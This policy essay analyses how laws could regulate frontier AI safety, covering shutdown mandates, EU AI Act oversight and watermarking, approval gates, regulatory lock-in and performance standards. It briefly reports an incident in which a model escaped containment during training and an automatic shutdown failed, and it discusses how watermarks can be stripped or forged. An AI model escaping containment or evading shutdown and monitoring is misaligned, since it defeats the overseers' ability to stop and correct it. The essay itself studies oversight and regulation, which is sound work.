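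The most serious argument concerns harms too large to learn from afterwards. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, takes the opposite view and defends leaving new technology mostly to general law that judges develop case by case. Like Coglianese and Crum, Dickinson doubts that lawmakers can know enough to write good technical rules. Large companies are also well placed to shape such rules in their own favour, and US agencies now face so many procedural hurdles that they often avoid updating rules. In the invented example, the yearly rewriting might not happen, and developers would be following an obsolete rule.

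*Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) also favours an open-ended norm for copyright, drawing on Kaplow's economics, because precise rules on training language models can quickly become obsolete. It concedes that such rules would give developers and copyright holders much-needed clarity. Courts can limit the norm's vagueness by deferring to technical guidelines from agencies or standards bodies, as they do in cybersecurity and environmental law.

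Case-by-case law works well when there are many cases and each does limited harm. Chatbots that defame people or infringe copyright will produce many such cases, and society can absorb the harm while judges work out what care requires. It could not absorb an engineered pandemic in the same way, and the first judgement explaining what a developer should have done might come only after the disaster it was needed to prevent. Dickinson's general defence of judicial learning does not remove this difficulty.

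The difficulty is worse for liability than for open-ended norms in general, because a regulator can apply a norm to conduct that has not hurt anyone. It could examine a release that caused no harm, decide that the testing was careless, and publish its reasons for other developers. Safety law can develop this way without a disaster, provided the regulator has the power to investigate and the expertise to judge. Where it has neither, a precise rule is more attractive, but only for requirements that someone already understands.

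### Whether AI makes precise law cheaper

AI itself could change these costs. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, expect legislators to use it to write more intricate statutes, which would leave the executive less room to fill in policy. Using AI this way would lower the first cost in Kaplow's account. Ohm (2025) goes further on the other costs in *Toward Compliance Zero*, and expects the cost of compliance to fall close to zero. Compliance work consists largely of reading rules, summarising documents and writing reports, which language models do well. Ohm goes through the EU's AI Act and concludes that software could at least partly automate every obligation in it.

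O'Keefe and Frazier also expect costs to fall, but by less. They think AI systems could run safety evaluations, watch for security incidents and file transparency reports. However, software cannot physically guard a data centre or shorten a legally required wait, such as a hypothetical six-month delay before developers could publish a model's weights.

One proposal is for "automatability triggers", under which a regulation would take effect only once AI tools had brought the cost of compliance below a set level. This would reduce the danger of regulating too early and help small companies, for which compliance is relatively more expensive. The proposal leaves the statutory wording for later work. That wording will probably be much easier to write for precise duties, because testing whether a tool can comply requires a clear account of what compliance is.

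The same problem limits Ohm's claim. Ohm concedes that compliance with ambiguous rules will be hard to automate. The AI Act has some of these rules, including a requirement that companies ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. A model can produce the training video, but it cannot determine how much literacy is sufficient. If automation makes precise rules cheaper to follow and does little for vague ones, it strengthens the case for precision.

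But AI might also get good at predicting what courts will decide, which would help norms. In the invented example, if AI cut the cost of writing the precise rule from $10 million to $4 million, the break-even point would fall from 22.5 decisions to 7.5. If AI instead cut the norm's cost per decision from $0.5 million to $0.2 million, the break-even point would rise to 90. AI Frontiers' *Hyperlaw* finds a similar tension in contracts, where AI makes it cheaper to fill gaps in advance but also reduces the benefit of filling them. Abramowicz (2026) leaves open whether the relative cost of legal services will rise or fall. There is no good reason yet to assume that AI will help rules more than norms.

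In a German copyright case that Ohm discusses, AI changed the content of a law. Copyright owners can opt out of some data mining if they do so in "machine readable" form, which many people took to mean a special file addressed to web-crawling software. A trial court in Hamburg held that ordinary terms of service could count, since state-of-the-art language models can read them. This updated the law without any work by the legislature, but it surprised anyone who had relied on the older reading.

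Ohm warns that if rules become easier to draft, lawmakers may make them too complex for people to understand, assuming that software can handle them, and that firms will then find loopholes. The Computing Research Association's *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) is more cautious. It proposes using AI to give regulations a clearer structure and automate parts of compliance, while the ordinary-language text stays authoritative and lawyers continue to interpret it.

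Making a precise rule also takes more than drafting it. Diver divides the work of rulemaking into finding out what a rule would do and getting the people who make it to agree. Even with unlimited help with drafting, a legislature would still need experiments to find out whether a safeguard works, and its members would still have to agree on how much risk to accept.

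## Writing a duty to use a named technique

Some safety methods may be well enough understood for a law to require them by name. The legislature then has to state the method, the systems it applies to, when the duty begins, what proof a developer must give, and any exceptions. A regulator that attaches a condition to a licence makes the same choices, but the condition binds only one firm, and the regulator can revise it when the licence is up for renewal.

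### The shutdown clause in SB 1047

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required frontier developers to be able to switch their models off.

| Element | What SB 1047 provided |
|---|---|
| Method | The capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which means stopping the training of the model and the operation of every copy and derivative that the developer controls |
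| Systems covered | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and models fine-tuned from them with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million |
| Moment | Before training begins |
| Proof | A written protocol describing when the developer would shut down, a yearly outside audit from 2026, and a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior |
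| Exception | A strict conflict with a federal contract |

When shutting a model down, the developer also had to consider whether this could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Because the duty began before training, a developer could not have argued later that adding a switch was too expensive. The words "that the developer controls" made it possible to obey the duty, since a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. But they meant that a developer who published a model's weights would have no duty to shut down those copies. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who were training or running models on their machines.

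For a first violation, developers faced fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and for later ones up to 30%. These fines applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If an auditor had found only that a developer had no switch, the Attorney General would probably have had to ask a court to order one.

The clause requires a capability but leaves the mechanism to the developer. "Promptly" could mean five minutes or five hours, and the clause doesn't require drills. Stopping a computer job is ordinary engineering, so there was good reason in 2024 to think a shutdown capability was feasible. It was less clear that a company could reliably stop everything during an emergency.

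An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 suggests this doubt was justified. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody halted the run by hand for another two and a half hours.

By then state legislators had mostly lost interest in the idea. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the "kill switch" one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions and reports that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains one.

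### The same duty as a mechanism and as a time limit

OpenAI now reports a much faster response. According to its November 2026 statement *Managing frontier AI risk*, it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this, which connects to every research job in which a model produces output, including output for training and testing. The output also stops if the system goes down.

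A drafter could use this example to write the shutdown duty more precisely in either of two ways. Both of the following texts are invented. As a required mechanism, the duty might read:

> Before training a covered model, a developer shall install a central control system that can stop every job that trains or runs the model. The jobs shall stop if the control system fails. The developer shall test the system every three months and keep the results for five years.

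As a maximum time to stop, it might read:

> From the first day of training, a developer shall be able to stop all training and all output of a covered model, including every copy the developer controls, within 60 seconds of a halt order from an authorised person. The developer shall demonstrate this in an unannounced drill every three months.

The mechanism version specifies what a developer must build, and an inspector can check compliance by looking at the system and its test records. But it makes one company's design a legal requirement. A developer that used a more reliable way to stop its models without a central system would be breaking the rule.

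The time-limit version allows any design, but the drafter has to justify the limit. OpenAI's figure shows that one company can stop one class of work in half a minute. It doesn't show that the company could stop the copies serving its customers as quickly, or that it should. An abrupt halt could hurt people if a hospital depended on one of those copies. The drafter might therefore set a limit of 60 seconds for research jobs and a longer one for models in public use.

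The drafter also has to decide when the time limit starts. OpenAI's 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene. If nobody ordered a halt until the end of the September incident, a limit that starts with the order would not cover any of the two and a half hours. A better rule would also limit the time between a serious alert and a decision, for example by requiring the job to stop after ten minutes unless an authorised person decides to let it continue. The mechanism version would not have been enough in September either, because OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed. The drills are probably the most valuable part of whichever version a legislature chooses.

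### Training data and human oversight in the AI Act

Several duties in the EU's AI Act look like technique mandates but differ greatly in how far they specify the technique. Article 10 covers the data behind "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could harm people.

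These provisions specify what a provider should look for, but not how to look or what result is good enough. Statisticians have long known that unrepresentative samples produce bad predictions, so the aim had solid support when the EU adopted the Act in 2024. There was much less evidence about how representative a dataset has to be before a system is safe to use. Schuett and colleagues wanted to keep data controls fairly abstract for a similar reason.

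Parts of the human oversight duty are more specific. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar control. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

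The two-person check is close to a pure technique mandate, and an inspector could verify it from records. But its exception is unusually wide. The check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas a false match can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception may remove the safeguard where it matters most.

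The evidence for human oversight was mixed. Research on "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, goes back at least to a 1999 paper that *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* cites. Legislators knew about the problem, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of it. But awareness may not cure the bias, and an inspector cannot easily observe it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the requirement hard to enforce and argues that a focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. As an alternative, Ben Green has proposed that institutions justify and evaluate a system before using it and then submit it to democratic review.

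There is little experience of how these duties work in practice. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the EU has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

### Marking AI output

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, and to make the output detectable as artificial. The duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026 and to older ones from 2 December. A company can have this duty without training a model. Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* gives the example of a firm that builds a branded generation tool on someone else's model. Kennedys' *The EU AI Act's draft Code of Practice* explains that systems are exempt if they help with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied.

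The Act makes marking compulsory but does not specify a technique. The solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and the provider may take cost into account. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes a voluntary code of practice that names two techniques, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark.

The EU legislated before anyone had a method that met all these criteria, at least for text. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, dates most of the research to 2023 or later. It finds that no single method satisfies the Act, because the properties that make a mark hard to remove also make it easier to abuse. If a watermark survives heavy editing, someone can rewrite the text to say something malicious and the mark will still attribute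 it to the original provider. Signed metadata prevents this forgery, but anyone can strip it out.

Using both metadata and a watermark helps, but an attacker can remove the metadata and then edit the watermarked text. The phrase about technical feasibility keeps the duty from requiring the impossible. It also lets a provider with a weak watermark argue that a stronger one wasn't feasible, which reduces the main advantage of a mandate.

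### Security controls for model weights

SB 1047 would have required "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before training began. The protections would have had to suit the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled attackers with substantial resources. The bill named three kinds of protection but no particular control. Similar duties are now common. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including state bills, the EU's code for general-purpose models and a proposal from Anthropic, and found security measures in all of them except Anthropic's.

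Access limits and encryption are the best-supported part of this duty because they have a long record in other industries, but they may not stop the most capable states. A drafter could reasonably require basic controls by name, such as encrypting stored weights, restricting who can copy them and logging every access, and leave open how developers defend against the strongest attackers. That would prevent a developer from omitting a routine control and arguing that its overall security was still reasonable.

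### Licences and approval gates

Under an ordinary rule, a developer may release a model, and the regulator has to find any violation afterwards. Under an approval gate, releasing the model is illegal until an official approves it. The developer has to supply evidence before the model can hurt anyone, and has a reason to do so quickly because delay costs it money. The regulator can also attach conditions to its approval, such as a working shutdown system.

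A gate can delay safe models along with dangerous ones. Officials may also become too cautious, since people will blame them for approving a model that causes a disaster but will rarely notice a useful model that arrives six months late. And an official reviewing an application still has to work out which test results show that a model is safe.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a partial answer in 2025 with their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a testing programme at the US Department of Energy and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and other technical material. Developers who released a model without complying, including as open source, would face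 a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

Release would require taking part in the programme, but not achieving a particular result. The department would start testing within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Within 360 days it would use the results to recommend a permanent system to Congress, which could include standards, certification and licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. When little is known, it makes sense for the government to gather evidence before deciding what to require. The law would still need a deadline for the tests, or officials could hold up a release indefinitely by asking for more material.

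An approval gate with no published criteria is much worse. Developers cannot prepare for it, and courts have little to judge a refusal against. Officials can treat similar models differently or favour companies they like. Other developers also learn nothing about safety from a refusal, so they may find it more useful to hire lobbyists than to improve their safeguards.

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, claimed that the US already had such a gate. The executive summary of its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* states that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". It names no model and cites no source. According to CSIS, an executive order in June set up only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. However, CSIS also reports that on 12 June the government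 issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive shows that the government can restrict a model without a licensing law, but it doesn't confirm ARI's claim that the government regularly prevents releases.

ARI's proposed remedy does not depend on the claim. ARI wants a regulator to publish minimum standards and update them on a fixed cycle. In an emergency, named senior officials could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this arrangement, a regulator could publish the level of dangerous ability that blocks a release and still keep the test questions secret, so that developers could not train their models on them.

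### When a mandate is worth having

A good mandate is quick to check. An inspector can watch a shutdown drill or read an access log without judging a company's whole approach to safety, so even a small agency could inspect every frontier developer.

Mandates also set a minimum standard. Careful developers may already encrypt their weights and test their shutdown systems, so requiring these steps would cost them little. The requirement would mainly affect firms that skip the steps to save time, and it would apply before an accident, whereas a damages claim comes afterwards.

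The case for requiring a named technique is strongest when the technique is cheap and useful under many views of the risk. Experts disagree about whether the greatest danger is misuse, theft or a model acting against its developer's wishes. A shutdown system helps against misuse of a hosted model, a model that misbehaves and ordinary software faults, so a legislature can require one without settling that dispute. By contrast, a duty to use interpretability tools does little good unless those tools turn out to work.

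A California Assembly analysis quotes a warning that early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting could leave society unprepared. Requiring a technique that proves ineffective or unnecessary does little damage if the technique takes few resources to use. Marking AI text may meet that condition, since Puccetti finds that it needs little computing power compared with generating the text and does not significantly lower the text's quality.

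However, the cost of a method should include whatever it needs to be useful. A shutdown system helps only if someone notices that a model should be stopped, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring requires about 20% extra computing during development. A legislature might therefore require every frontier developer to have a tested shutdown system, but require monitoring on that scale only for the most dangerous training runs.

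## How technique mandates lock in immature methods

A method that is cheap and well supported when a legislature first requires it can still do harm ten years later if firms must keep using it after someone has found a better one. This persistence is usually called lock-in. It builds up in steps, even if everyone acts sensibly at each one.

Suppose a law orders AI developers to screen requests with one particular kind of filter. Developers pay to build it into their products, and they can't get that money back if the law changes. Other companies start selling the filter, and auditors write checklists for it. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) points out that a rule naming a technology guarantees its seller a market, even if no one intended it to. The developers, sellers and auditors then have a reason to defend the rule.

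The rule also changes which inventions are profitable. Suppose, using invented figures, that the required filter costs a developer $4 million a year to run, and a new filter costs $3 million and stops twice as many attacks. Without the rule, the developer would switch and save $1 million a year. Under the rule, it must keep the old filter, so adding the new one would raise its annual cost to $7 million. Making the old filter 25% cheaper would save $1 million a year immediately, so research money will tend to go toward reducing the old filter's cost.

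A regulator that wants to allow the new filter has to gather evidence, consult and often defend its decision in court. An official also has to sign the change, knowing that people will ask who removed the safeguard if an attack follows. As with approval gates, this fear of blame encourages caution. Its influence is the hardest part to document, because officials seldom record it.

### Forced password changes

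Organisations made staff change their passwords every few months so that a thief with an old password would lose access. According to Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, this had been standard practice for over 25 years before anyone measured whether it worked. They took the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at their university and wrote a program that made small changes to a user's old password, such as raising a digit by one. When the program could test guesses against a stolen password file, it found the next password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. With only a few guesses at a login page, it found the password for 17%. Forced changes therefore stopped this attack on most accounts, but protected people much less than security staff had assumed.

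The official advice took 22 years to catch up fully. Many of the rules on regular password changes go back to a 2003 recommendation from NIST, the US standards institute. G DATA's *Changing passwords regularly damages security* (2020) reports that William Burr, who wrote the recommendation, later called it outdated and even harmful. In 2017 NIST said that organisations should not force regular changes. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid forced changes unless someone may have stolen the password. They also forbid requiring a mixture of letters, digits and symbols.

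Companies were slower still. In 2020, Germany's information security agency dropped its advice to change passwords regularly. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) surveyed readers of the agency's newsletter before and after. In 2019, 39 of 54 respondents described a policy with forced changes. In 2023, 28 of 80 did, but 45% reported forced changes when asked directly. Many respondents still believed that the changes improved security. Five cited official requirements and three cited their customers. One, whose company was trying to abandon the practice, wrote that the auditor still had to be convinced.

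Suppliers had built the old advice into their products too. The software company d.vinci made users choose a new password every 90 days because the German agency recommended it, and removed the feature about 15 months after the agency dropped the recommendation. In the US, a 1997 rule on electronic signatures in the drug industry still required companies in June 2026 to have passwords "periodically checked, recalled, or revised" for reasons such as "password aging" (eCFR, *Controls for identification codes/passwords*). A company could arguably comply by checking passwords without changing them, but a cautious one may make users change them anyway.

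The German advice was voluntary, and a firm can usually drop forced password changes by switching off a setting. If audits, contracts and habit can keep a method in use even then, a statute would presumably keep it in use longer. But this delay involved many firms for which security is a side issue, whereas the few frontier developers employ their own researchers and would hear of a better method quickly.

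The long wait for evidence is more worrying for AI. Zhang and colleagues had no comparable accounts without forced password changes, so they could not tell whether the policy also led people to pick weaker passwords. A mandate that covers every frontier developer would also leave researchers without a comparison group.

### The scrubber requirement

The 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act provide better evidence about invention. They required most new coal-fired power plants to use scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust. The scrubbers had to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide, or 70% if the plant's emissions were already very low. Many plants could have cut emissions by burning low-sulphur coal instead, but Congress wanted to protect the jobs of miners who dug high-sulphur coal.

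In 1990 Congress repealed the 90% requirement and introduced tradable permits. From 1995, plants needed a permit for each ton they emitted, and a plant that removed more than 90% could sell its spare permits.

Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, tested how this changed what inventors worked on. He used US patents on sulphur dioxide control to measure the stock of knowledge, giving less weight to old patents and to those too recent to have spread. He then compared this measure with the performance of 180 scrubbers, controlling for coal prices and the regulations each plant faced.

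Inventors filed more scrubber patents before 1990 than after. The earlier patents made scrubbers cheaper to run but had almost no effect on how much sulphur dioxide the scrubbers removed. The patents of the 1990s also lowered running costs, and each year's worth of them raised removal efficiency by about 1.6%. Of the scrubbers installed under the 1977 rules, 44% removed exactly 90% of the sulphur dioxide and only 17% removed more. Of those installed from 1990, 73% removed at least 95%.

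This matches the invented filter example, in which the law rewards only cheaper compliance. But either the technique mandate or the fixed 90% target in the 1977 rule could have caused the pattern. Nobody gained by removing more than the target required, and a performance standard with the same target would have had the same fault.

Requiring scrubbers also discouraged plants from using low-sulphur coal. Popp cites an estimate that switching fuels accounted for about 55% of the emission cuts in 1995, once plants could choose how to reduce emissions, though cheaper rail transport had also made low-sulphur coal more attractive.

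The study suggests that AI developers would put real effort into whatever the law required, mostly to make it cheaper. It can't show how long the effect would last in AI, because a power plant keeps its scrubber for decades, while a developer replaces its models every few months and could rebuild its safeguards at the same time. The study also depended on knowing the percentage of the harmful substance that each device removed, and AI regulators rarely have a comparable figure.

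### Workplace rules that nobody updated

When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970, it ordered the agency to adopt existing industry safety guidelines within two years. Business groups had asked for this because they wanted certainty. But the private bodies that wrote the guidelines had never meant them to be binding, and some of the guidelines reflected manufacturers' own specifications (Levin, *Politics and Polarity*, 1979). OSHA was soon enforcing rules on split toilet seats and the number of knotholes in a wooden ladder.

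OSHA deleted about 1,000 such provisions in 1978. A second round went more slowly. In May 1982 the agency proposed to drop 194 more, most of which only said what employers "should" do. Its *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards* (1984) removed 153 of them 21 months later. OSHA was still clearing out old text in 2019, when it finished the fourth phase of its *Standards Improvement Project*.

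Replacing a rule takes longer than deleting one. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, examined 58 major rules that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. The rules took 93 months on average from the first public sign of work to the final text, and the slowest took 19 years. The true average is probably longer, because the report left out rules that OSHA had started but not finished. OSHA based hundreds of its requirements on about 200 industry standards, and the vast majority of those had not changed since it adopted them.

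Levin provides some evidence that union support made detailed specifications harder to repeal. Unions liked these specifications because their shop-floor representatives could police them, and OSHA had to win the unions over before each departure from past practice. This is closer to pressure from a constituency than to private fear of blame, but both discourage repeal.

Slow revision also affects performance standards. Shapiro and McGarity reported in *Reorienting OSHA* (1989) that OSHA's exposure limits for roughly 100 chemicals were laxer than those recommended by a leading expert body. A witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which deals with labour policy, that a new limit on silica dust would arrive 41 years after work on it began. But employers can always do better than an outdated limit, whereas they break the law if they stop using an outdated method that it requires.

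OSHA is an extreme case. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that OSHA takes 50% longer than the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make a rule. Courts require OSHA to show that each rule is feasible in every industry affected, and it covers more than 8 million worksites. A regulator of frontier AI would need to study only a few companies. But even at the EPA's pace of about five years per rule, a rule that officials began in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, would only now be coming into force.

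### If a legislature had acted in 2023

Suppose a legislature in 2023 had asked the leading developers how they made their models safe, then required every developer to do the same. The leading developers would probably have described fine-tuning on human ratings, teams that probe a model before release, and plans to watermark AI output.

Every major developer could still comply with the first of these. The harm would depend on the wording. If the statute had said "human ratings", a developer that wanted to use another model's ratings instead would have needed permission, even if its tests showed that those ratings worked better. And a developer releasing open weights would have satisfied the law with a safeguard that others can remove fairly easily.

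A rule requiring people to probe models before release would have left a gap rather than blocked a better method. Such probing is still worth doing, but OpenAI's containment failure of September 2026 arose during research, before any release, so a check at release would have come too late. The rule might also have given legislators the impression that they had dealt with the problem.

A law mandating one text-watermarking technique from 2023 would have required every provider to use a method vulnerable to removal or forgery, since Puccetti found that no single method resists both.

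Some mandates from 2023 would still make sense today, such as a duty to encrypt stored weights and log who copies them. Encryption and logging were already old when the first chatbots appeared, which suggests that a method's age when the law adopts it is a fair guide to how long the law will stay useful. No legislature tested this, though, so nobody can say how much a premature mandate would have slowed developers.

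### Compute thresholds

Legislators did write one technical choice from 2023 into law, the threshold of 10^26 training operations. The threshold is a proxy for dangerous ability rather than a safety technique, but it can become outdated in the same way. If it stops tracking dangerous ability, every duty that depends on it will apply to the wrong companies.

A law that applies to AI models above a fixed amount of training compute can become too broad and too narrow at once. Suppose, using invented rates, that the price of computing power and the amount needed to reach a given ability both halve each year. A training run of 10^26 operations that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost $12.5 million in 2026, so the law would cover much smaller companies than its drafters intended. Meanwhile, a model as capable as the weakest one covered in 2023 would need only 1.25 × 10^25 operations, so the law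 would no longer cover it.

How much the second problem matters depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to monitor the most capable current models, a fixed threshold may work for some time, because those models will usually exceed it. But the threshold gets worse every year at catching every model that could help someone build a weapon.

The threshold has also spread since it first appeared in 2023, to California's vetoed SB 1047, SB 53 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Correcting it in one statute would leave the others unchanged, much as the drug industry's password rule stayed in place after NIST changed its guidance. A threshold is easier to correct than a technique in one respect, because nobody has to replace equipment, but companies just below the line will argue against changing it.

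### Mandates that moved technology forward

Defenders of mandates can reply that firms often don't develop safety technology until a law forces them to. The best-documented case concerns nitrogen oxides, which coal-fired power plants also emit. Hounshell and co-authors used patents from Japan, Germany and the United States and found that innovation in controlling them came only after strict regulation, and that later generations of the equipment became cheaper. Popp (2004), in *International Innovation and Diffusion of Air Pollution Control Technologies*, found that American inventors built on earlier patents from countries that had adopted strict rules sooner.

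This is a serious objection to leaving developers alone, but a weaker argument for mandating a particular technique. A demanding limit on emissions can create a market for new equipment without specifying the equipment. Patent counts show that even the scrubber requirement led to many inventions, but those inventions did little to clean the air.

A mandate can also spread a method that already works. OSHA requires employers to fit devices that keep heavy machinery from starting while someone cleans or repairs it. GAO reported that OSHA credited this rule with a 55% fall in machinery deaths at ten steel producers between 1990 and 1997. OSHA was judging its own rule and the sample was small, so the figure may overstate the effect. But the method was simple, and the hazard has hardly changed since. Few AI safeguards meet these conditions, apart from basic security and perhaps the ability to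 switch a model off.

### Drafting devices against lock-in

A drafter who still wants to name a technique can write the statute so that it is easier to leave behind. An equivalent-method clause (the wording is invented) might read:

> A developer may use another method if it shows the regulator that the method protects at least as well. If the regulator does not refuse in writing within 60 days, the developer may proceed.

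The deadline matters because a cautious official could otherwise block a new method by not replying. Montgomery and colleagues doubt that such clauses encourage as much innovation as a true performance standard, since a firm has to spend money looking for an alternative without knowing whether the regulator will accept it. A deeper problem in AI is that showing two methods protect equally well requires a trustworthy measure of protection, and if one existed, the legislature could have set a performance standard instead. Without such a measure, the clause may be useless, or officials may accept weak evidence.

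US air pollution law instead set a standard that could tighten as technology improved. Under the 1977 amendments, large new plants had to use the "best available control technology", which officials determined case by case. Popp describes how an applicant could have a stricter technology ruled out because it would eliminate local jobs, until new guidance in 1987 made that harder. This kind of standard can also discourage invention, because regulators may require a firm that develops a better technology to use it. Popp mentions this possibility but doesn't test it.

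An expiry date forces a decision about whether to keep a rule, because its supporters must make the case for it again before it lapses. Under an ordinary rule, nobody has to defend keeping the old method, and a firm that benefits from it gains from every year of delay. There is some evidence that deadlines speed up officials. Nine of the 58 OSHA rules had deadlines set by Congress or a court, and they took 55 months on average, about half as long as the others. At least three of the nine were also exempt from some procedural steps, so the deadlines can't explain the whole difference.

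But an expiry date can also end a good rule. Companies that dislike a rule may stall its replacement until the rule expires. Shapiro and McGarity noted that industries facing expensive new duties save money by postponing them. A legislature could keep the old duty in force for a year after the expiry date if the regulator has published a draft replacement but not finished it. Otherwise, legislators may renew the rule automatically to avoid a gap, and the review becomes a formality.

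Delegation means putting the duty in the statute and the named method in a technical annex that a regulator can amend. The EU's AI Act does this for its 10^25 threshold, which the European Commission can change without new legislation. This avoids the slow legislative process, but rulemaking may also be slow, as OSHA's 93 months show. In the late 1980s OSHA tried to update its chemical exposure limits in bulk and finished in 15 months, but a court then threw out the entire update. The statute therefore has to say how much evidence the regulator needs to make a change. It should also say whether a reference to an outside technical standard means the current version or the version in force when the law passed. Using the older version freezes the method, while using the current one lets a private body, possibly one influenced by its members' products, rewrite a legal duty.

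A trial waiver exempts a developer from the required method for a fixed period so that it can test another. This can provide the comparison that was missing for passwords. With software, the developer can often run the old safeguard alongside the new one and record what each catches, so users lose no protection during the test. Running both costs more, and a developer may seek repeated extensions until the waiver becomes permanent. The developer may also report only favorable results, so the waiver should end automatically and require it to publish everything it measured. For rare catastrophes, even a well-run trial may end without a real attack on either safeguard, and the regulator would have to rely on staged attacks to decide.

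## Writing a performance standard

A performance standard needs a reliable measure of how well people are protected. For AI, choosing a limit is usually easier than working out how to tell whether a model has crossed it.

### The five parts

A performance standard has to state an outcome, a measure that stands for it, a limit, a test procedure and a consequence for failing. This invented duty has all five:

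> A developer shall ensure that a model it offers to the public does not give users meaningful help in making a biological weapon. Before release, and every three months afterwards, an accredited tester shall send the complete system 1,000 hazardous requests, drawn at random from a large set that the regulator keeps secret. The model passes if it gives harmful answers to no more than four. If it fails, the developer shall keep it from the public until it passes a new test.

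The first sentence of the standard gives the outcome, which nobody can test directly. If a law gives only the outcome, people will disagree about what it requires. New Zealand rewrote its building law in 1991 around broad aims such as health and safety, and let builders choose their own methods. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes what followed. The code gave little detail on keeping out moisture, and neither local councils nor private certifiers could judge the new wall claddings that builders started to use. By some estimates, up to 18,000 homes leaked. The official reviews still supported performance standards, but recommended making someone accountable for checking the results.

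The measure in the invented duty is the share of hazardous requests that get a harmful answer. A measure needs evidence linking it to the outcome. After contaminated hamburgers killed four children in 1993, US food regulators made meat plants test for two kinds of bacteria. The regulators had good studies of salmonella, so they set enforceable limits for it. They had no comparable data for E. coli, the cause of the outbreak, so inspectors checked that plants ran the tests but could not penalise them for a bad result.

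The duty is based on a maximum failure rate of 1%, or ten requests in 1,000. The test allows only four failures because a model that fails too often can still pass by chance. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would give nine or fewer harmful answers in almost half of all tests, but four or fewer in only about 3%.

This margin for error also makes some models fail even though they meet the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail the test more often than it passed. A bigger test helps with both problems. With 10,000 requests, the tester could allow about 80 harmful answers, and the 0.5% model would almost certainly pass.

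The procedure must also cover repeat attempts. The 1% model has a 3% chance of passing each time, so a developer that could take the test 24 times without changing anything would have about an even chance of passing. The law should count every attempt, or require the developer to show what it changed between attempts.

The simplest consequence of failing the standard is keeping the model off the market. A drafter who doubts that the standard's measure is reliable can choose a milder consequence, such as further tests or a report to the regulator. Montgomery and colleagues suggest large penalties where fraud or evasion is likely.

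### Limits on harm, risk, capability and safeguard failure

The hypothetical duty limits how often a safeguard may fail. A drafter could instead limit the harm, the risk of harm, or what the model can do. All figures in this table are invented.

| Limit on | AI example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Coding agents may wrongly delete customers' data in no more than one session in a million | Reliable incident reports |
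| Risk | A release may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people by no more than one in 100,000 | Estimates of who might attack, how, and with what success |
| Capability | Without extra safeguards, a model may not raise novices' success on a set of laboratory tasks by more than ten percentage points over internet search | Trials with people, or a test that predicts their results |
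| Safeguard failure | The complete system may give harmful answers to no more than 1% of hazardous requests | A good set of requests and a reliable way to grade answers |

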